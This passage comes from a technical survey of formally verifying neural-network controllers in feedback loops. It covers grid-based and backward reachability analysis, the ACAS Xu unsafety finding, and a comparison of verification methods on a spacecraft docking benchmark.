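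The original network handled that starting state correctly, but Bastani and colleagues point out that it may fail from others. The argument is also easy for this game because the ball's return time has a known limit and both the game and the tree are piecewise linear. For a cart-pole, the same group checked only the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the plant.

### Dividing the state space into cells

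Dividing a bounded state space into finitely many cells guarantees that the search ends. For each cell, the tool finds every cell the loop can enter in one step and records these transitions as arrows in a graph. Every real run follows the arrows, though some paths along them match no real run. Once the search finds no new cells, its answer covers runs of any length.

In their study of the taxiing aircraft, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues searched such a graph in both directions. They first followed the arrows forward from all positions within 10 metres of the centre line and all headings within 10° of it. With the controller acting once per second, the set of possible cells shrank to a small area around the centre line and stopped changing after 20 seconds. This proves that the aircraft steers toward the centre and stays near it.

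The program checks the requirement to stay on the runway by working backward. It marks the unsafe cells, then keeps marking cells that have an arrow to a marked cell until it finds no more. The unmarked cells form an inductive invariant. They made up 90% of the state space at one action per second, but 0% at 100 actions per second.

The cells must be small enough that the extra arrows don't connect safe cells to unsafe ones. A finer grid helps, but it is practical only for systems with few variables. With the aircraft study's 128 divisions per variable, a system with four variables would need 268 million cells, and one with six would need more than 4 trillion.

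### Searching backward from the unsafe set

A backward search can also work with continuous sets. It finds the states that lead to an unsafe state in one step, then in two, and so on. If the search runs out of new states without reaching the initial set, the system is safe forever. If no safe state reaches its first unsafe state after exactly k steps, the inductive step of k-induction holds for that k.

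Working backward from the unsafe set helps when runs spread out. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) gives the example of a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. A single convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle, so a forward analysis raises a false alarm. The backward analysis finds the states that lead to a collision and confirms that the robot doesn't start in any of them. If the controller always avoids the obstacle, the true set of earlier states that lead to a collision is empty, and the search could stop at once.

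Neural networks are hard to run in reverse. A ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input, so an output of 0 doesn't determine the input, and many weight matrices have no inverse. Rober and colleagues therefore ignore the network at first and find every state from which some permitted action leads to the obstacle. They then bound the network's output between linear functions over that region and use these bounds to discard states in which the network wouldn't choose such an action.

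Like forward analysis, this method accumulates error with each step, in this case going backward from the obstacle. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) found that splitting the region of earlier states reduces the error only up to a point, because the loose bounds from the steps nearer the obstacle remain. Splitting the obstacle as well made the error almost ten times smaller for the same computation time.

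In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) avoided these bounds by combining a backward search with a grid. The ACAS Xu system tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its early design used a very large table, which researchers compressed into 45 neural networks with six layers of 50 neurons each. Many groups have tested verifiers on these networks, but mostly on single decisions.

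Bak and Tran round the aircraft's state to the nearest point on a grid before the network reads it, so the network gives a single command in each cell. The program finds that command by running the network once, which works for any size or type of network. For a fixed command, the aircraft's motion over one second is linear in their model, so the program can compute the earlier states exactly.

A state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. Bak and Tran divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces by position, speed, heading and previous command. From each piece, their program steps back one second at a time and keeps only the cells in which the network would have given the required command. It stops when no earlier states remain, which proves the piece unreachable, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which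 counts as a starting state.

The search found failures within a minute, and these also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. Bak and Tran had assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight, so the failures don't come from noise or delay. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. The result applies to the neural version of an early ACAS Xu prototype, not to every version of the system.

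Random simulation rarely finds such cases. In encounters where the vertical separation changes over time, 150 million simulations produced about seven failures, all with the system's own aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less. The backward search found a failure with that aircraft flying at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. With both aircraft at fixed speeds, a proof took 61 seconds, which is at most about 2.2 processor hours. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler system at the same speeds used 74 million cells and 227 processor hours. However, the forward method can allow for sensor errors and slow pilots, and its proof doesn't depend on rounding the network's inputs.

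If the grid is too coarse, the search may find a failure that occurs only in the rounded system. Bak and Tran then halve the cell sizes and search again. They prove that this eventually yields either a real failure of the original system or a safety proof for a rounded one. A proof for the rounded system doesn't apply to the original, because the network may choose a different command between grid points. A manufacturer could solve this by building the rounding into the controller, which usually reduces performance slightly.

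## Spacecraft docking: one problem tried with each method

Several groups have tried to verify a learned controller that steers one spacecraft slowly towards another until they dock. Between them they have used reachable sets, k-induction, a grid and certificates, so the methods can be compared on roughly the same system.

### The task

Ravaioli and colleagues published the task in 2022 as a test for safe reinforcement learning. An active craft, the deputy, moves in a plane around a passive craft, the chief, which stays at the origin. The state has four variables: the deputy's position (x, y) in metres and its velocity (ẋ, ẏ) in metres per second, where a dot marks a rate of change. The controller sets two thrusts, F₁ and F₂, of at most 1 newton in either direction, and the craft has a mass of 12 kg:

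ẍ = 0.0000032x + 0.0021ẏ + F₁/12
ÿ = −0.0021ẋ + F₂/12

The terms without thrust come from the orbit. At 100 metres they are about a hundredth of what full thrust can produce. The equations are linear, so the plant is much simpler than a quadrotor or a double pendulum. The nonlinear parts are the network and a speed limit that becomes stricter as the deputy gets closer:

√(ẋ² + ẏ²) ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205·√(x² + y²)

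The speed limit is about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres from the chief and 0.2 m/s at the chief. The thrusters are strong enough to keep the deputy within it. If the deputy approaches at the limit from 100 metres away, the limit falls by 0.0008 m/s each second, while full thrust can cut the speed by at least 0.083 m/s each second. A controller that always braked near the limit would therefore make the limit an inductive invariant. The hard part is proving that a given network always brakes this way.

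### Reachability in the 2026 competition

The competition's controller has two hidden layers of 256 tanh units (smooth functions with values between −1 and 1) and acts once per second. The deputy starts 70 to 106 metres from the chief along each axis, with each velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s, and must keep to the speed limit for 40 seconds. The requirement does not include docking, and even if the deputy flew at the limit throughout, it would still end more than 80 metres from the chief.

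Only CORA and JuliaReach have a listed result. CORA ran for 95 seconds without finding a proof. Sasaki and colleagues report that the simulated runs seemed stable, but that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach also failed on the full start set, but it proved the property in 7 seconds after its developers halved the range of start velocities to ±0.14 m/s.

CORA's result looks like the usual build-up of error from step to step. The plant has no friction, so only the controller slows the craft, and an analysis that captures only part of how thrust depends on velocity also captures only part of the braking. Suppose the upper bound on thrust along one axis is 0.1 newtons too high at every step and nothing corrects the error. After 40 seconds, the bound on velocity along that axis is 0.33 m/s too high, which is most of the speed limit, and the bound on position is almost 7 metres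 too high.

In their overall assessment, Sasaki and colleagues describe the plant and controller as fairly simple and instead blame the speed limit, the only nonlinear requirement of its kind in the competition. The states that satisfy it don't form a convex set, and a tool that compares sets with linear inequalities can't check it directly.

The start set also leaves very little room for error. At its corner nearest the chief, 99 metres away, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest starting speed is 0.396 m/s. Halving the start velocities raises this margin from 0.007 to 0.205 m/s, but it also cuts the volume of the start set to a quarter. JuliaReach's success on the smaller set is therefore consistent with both explanations.

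The curved shape of the limit is probably not the main obstacle, because linear inequalities can approximate it closely. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) replaces the length of a vector with its largest projection onto 400 evenly spaced directions, with an error of about 0.003%. The distance from the chief is also never less than (x + y)/√2, with equality in the nearest corner. Together these give 400 linear inequalities that guarantee the speed limit and are almost exact where the margin is smallest. If CORA still failed with these inequalities, the likely cause would be the growth of its sets.

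### k-induction with a redesigned controller

Mandal and colleagues used k-induction to study whether the deputy eventually reaches the chief, which is a liveness property. They began with the original design, which has two layers of 256 units. Verification was slow, and in many regions the network verifier Marabou found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the deputy started about 0.7 metres from the chief, almost at rest, and moved steadily away for many steps before turning back.

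They then redesigned the controller to make it easier to verify:

- The network has two layers of 20 ReLUs.
- Training starts within 5 metres of the chief instead of 150.
- The reward depends on |x| + |y| instead of the straight-line distance.
- The network no longer receives its speed and the current speed limit as extra inputs.

The new controller flies more directly to the chief, but |x| + |y| still doesn't fall at every step. The property checked is therefore weaker, requiring only that after k steps either |x| + |y| or |ẋ| + |ẏ| is lower than before by more than a fixed amount ε. If |x| + |y| never fell, |ẋ| + |ẏ| would have to keep falling by more than ε until it was negative, which is impossible. So the deputy must start moving towards the chief at some point.

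The check covered positions up to 25 metres from the chief along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 m/s. Mandal and colleagues divided this region into 25 parts and split any part that timed out, which gave 71 subregions. Marabou proved the property in all of them, with k between 1 and 12. The median time was 1.8 seconds, the average was 194 seconds, and the longest was 4,296 seconds. All 71 together took nearly four hours. Regions near the chief took the most time and needed the most splitting.

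This doesn't prove that the deputy docks, since it could move closer once and then turn away. Mandal and colleagues would also need to show that, once the deputy is moving towards the chief, it always gets closer by some minimum amount within k steps, which they leave to future work. The argument also relies on the property holding at every state along a run, so it applies only while the deputy stays inside the region they checked. The argument does not cover the speed limit.

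They had first tried describing the position by distance and angle, which made the property simpler. But in those coordinates the plant's equations became highly nonlinear, and OVERT's approximations were too complicated to use.

### False cycles on a grid

Mandal and colleagues also tried a grid of cells joined by arrows, as in the study of the taxiing aircraft. The grid covered positions within 10 metres and velocities within 1.6 m/s. This method proves docking only if the resulting graph has no cycles outside the goal and no path that leaves the grid.

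Even with smaller cells, they found cycles of increasing length, and every cell had a path out of the grid. In one example, the deputy moves towards the chief through three cells. The next arrow leads to a cell where one velocity has changed sign, and the path then leads away from the chief. This path may not match any real run.

Extra arrows are a bigger problem here than in the aircraft's safety proof, because even one false cycle makes it look possible for the deputy to circle forever.

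The group also tried to compute a series of sets leading from the start to the goal, and another leading backward from the goal. Neither worked. They could not find forward sets that ended inside the goal, and they had trouble finding large enough earlier sets when working backward.

### Certificates for safety and docking together

The group's most complete result is in Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. It uses a second network, V, that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

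- **Start:** V is at most 1 at every start.
- **Progress:** if V is at most 1 and the deputy has not docked, V falls by at least 10⁻⁷ in the next step.
- **Safety:** V is at least 1.00001 in every unsafe state.

A run that starts with V at most 1 can't become unsafe before it docks, because V would have to rise. V also has a lowest possible value, so it can't fall forever and the deputy must eventually dock. The proof bounds the docking time only very loosely, since it allows up to 10 million steps for V to fall by 1. Most of the networks the group simulated docked in 50 to 60 steps on average from starts within 10 metres.

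Safety was also harder to learn than docking in those simulations. A network with two layers of 32 units docked in every run but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of them. A network with two layers of 64 units did both in every run, while one with two layers of 200 units was safe in 92%.

For the proofs, the controller has two layers of 20 ReLUs and the certificate has two layers of 30. The program trains both together and retrains them on any counterexamples that Marabou finds. The deputy starts at rest in a square around the chief, and the goal is a square that extends 0.35 metres from the chief in each direction. The deputy is unsafe if it breaks the speed limit or moves more than 1 metre outside the start square.

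Filtering makes the certificate easier to learn. The program sets V to −10 in every docked state and 1.2 in every unsafe state, and uses the network only for the remaining states. The safety condition then holds automatically. The progress condition also becomes easier to satisfy near the goal, because V drops as soon as the deputy docks. Marabou still has to prove that no step from a state with V at most 1 leads to an unsafe state.

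Mandal and colleagues ran five trials for each start square, with a limit of 12 hours per trial.

| Start square | Plain certificates verified | Filtered certificates verified | Average time, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.4 hours |
| ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
| ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | none succeeded |
| ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | none succeeded |

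Composition extends the proof to larger regions by dividing the journey into stages. The first controller and certificate cover starts within 3 metres. The second controller covers starts within 5 metres, but it only has to bring the deputy to a state where the first certificate is at most 1, and the first controller then completes the docking. Each later stage works the same way, so its controller doesn't have to learn the whole journey.

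| Stage | Start square | Cumulative time, fastest trials | Trials verified at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3 m | 1.0 hour | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | ±5 m | 1.8 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | ±7 m | 2.5 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | ±9 m | 3.6 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | ±11 m | 5.7 hours | 5 of 5 |

The total of 5.7 hours counts only the fastest of the five trials at each stage, so achieving it would require running the five trials in parallel. The finished system is also more complicated than a single network, because it contains five controllers and has to evaluate the certificates in flight to decide when to switch. At 2 metres per stage, extending the square to 106 metres would take another 48 stages, though stages farther from the chief might cover more distance.

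### The size of each query

Mandal and colleagues argue that docking takes too many steps for plain unrolling. The table compares the number of ReLUs in each kind of query, with 40 for each copy of the controller and 60 for each copy of the certificate. It leaves out the extra units that describe the speed limit.

| Query | Networks it contains | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unrolled steps | 50 controllers | 2,000 |
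| k-induction with k = 12 | 12 controllers | 480 |
| Progress condition, single certificate | 1 controller, 2 copies of the certificate | 160 |
| Progress condition, later stage of a composition | 1 controller, 2 copies each of 2 certificates | 280 |

The certificate appears twice because the check compares V before and after the step. In a later stage, the previous certificate also appears because it defines the goal.

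A smaller query doesn't necessarily reduce total computation, because the certificate check covers a larger region. The group also splits each check into many smaller queries, which the program repeats after each round of retraining.

The 2,000 ReLUs also don't mean that unrolling would have failed. Mandal and colleagues give no running time for such a query, and OVERT handled more than twice as many ReLUs on the large TORA problem. But 50 steps is only about the average time to dock, so a proof covering every starting state would need a longer horizon.

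### A later proof from the competition's distance

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) return to step-by-step reachability in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, but their controllers are trained logic circuits that compare each state variable with fixed thresholds. The thresholds divide the state space into cells, and the circuit gives the same thrust everywhere in a cell. This property is built into the circuits, whereas Bak and Tran obtained it by rounding the inputs of an existing aircraft network.

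The program follows boxes of states and cuts each box wherever it crosses a cell boundary. Each piece has one exact thrust, so approximating a network introduces no error. Because the plant is linear, the program can also compute exactly how far each box extends after a step. It can merge boxes that fall in the same cell to limit their number.

If a box might break the speed limit, the program searches for a safer thrust in that cell. If it finds none, it goes back a step and tries to change an earlier action. For docking, the suggested thrusts come from a backup controller that heads for the chief at 0.15 m/s. The program changes the controller only in particular cells.

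Kresse and colleagues verified three controllers from a start set larger than the competition's, with positions from 70 to 120 metres on each axis and the same velocities. They proved that the spacecraft docks and that it stays within the speed limit, even between control steps. The proofs took more than 850 steps and ended only when every box had reached the goal.

| Controller | Safe runs before repair, from the start set | Cells changed | Total time |
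|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 0.25 hours |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0.38 hours |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 1.09 hours |

The third controller was clearly unsafe before the repair, yet the program changed less than 0.001% of its cells. The first controller had no failures in simulation, so the five changes to it may have removed rare failures, or they may have been needed only because the computed sets were too large.

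These proofs are evidence that the speed limit didn't cause the competition's failures. Kresse and colleagues kept the nonlinear limit, and their start set has the same margin of 0.007 m/s in its nearest corner. They also covered more than 20 times as many steps. The main change was a controller whose output the program could compute exactly, which suggests that errors from the tanh network matter more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the new controllers may also brake differently.

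Kresse and colleagues list the competition's own network as unverified. All its simulated runs from their start set were safe, but 4.8% of the runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the chief were unsafe. The network therefore cannot be proved safe for every direction of approach.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses this plant and a one-second control period. Its controller adds a bounded neural network correction to a standard linear controller, so the study doesn't solve the competition's problem either.

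### Why the results are not a controlled comparison

The methods share a plant, but almost everything else differs.

| Attempt | Controller | Start states | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (Sasaki and colleagues) | fixed network, 2 × 256 tanh | 70 to 106 m on each axis, moving | no proof for the full start set |
| k-induction (Mandal and colleagues) | redesigned network, 2 × 20 ReLU | within 25 m on each axis, moving | the deputy eventually moves towards the chief |
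| Composed certificates (Mandal and colleagues) | five networks, each 2 × 20 ReLU, trained with their certificates | within 11 m on each axis, at rest | speed limit and docking |
| Logic circuits (Kresse and colleagues) | new circuits, two of them repaired | 70 to 120 m on each axis, moving | speed limit and docking |

The start regions matter because the method that handles starts at 100 metres may have trouble near the chief, where the deputy has to make finer manoeuvres. The competition's 40-second task never reaches that part of the approach. The certificates cover it, but not a deputy that starts far away or moving quickly.

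The models of time also differ. The competition and the logic-circuit proofs include the motion between control steps, while the certificates check the speed limit only at the steps. The difference is probably small, because thrust is constant during each step. The velocity therefore changes almost along a straight line, and the speed is highest at the start or end of the step.

The running times measure different things as well. The certificate times include training, the logic-circuit times include repair, and the k-induction times cover only verification. Kresse and colleagues also ran their reachability analysis on a graphics processor.

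The biggest difference is that only the competition required tools to verify a fixed network. Mandal and colleagues changed the network's size, inputs and reward until k-induction worked, and trained the certificate controllers on counterexamples until they passed. Kresse and colleagues chose a type of controller that is easy to analyse, then repaired two of the three controllers. The competition's tanh network still has no proof for its full start set.
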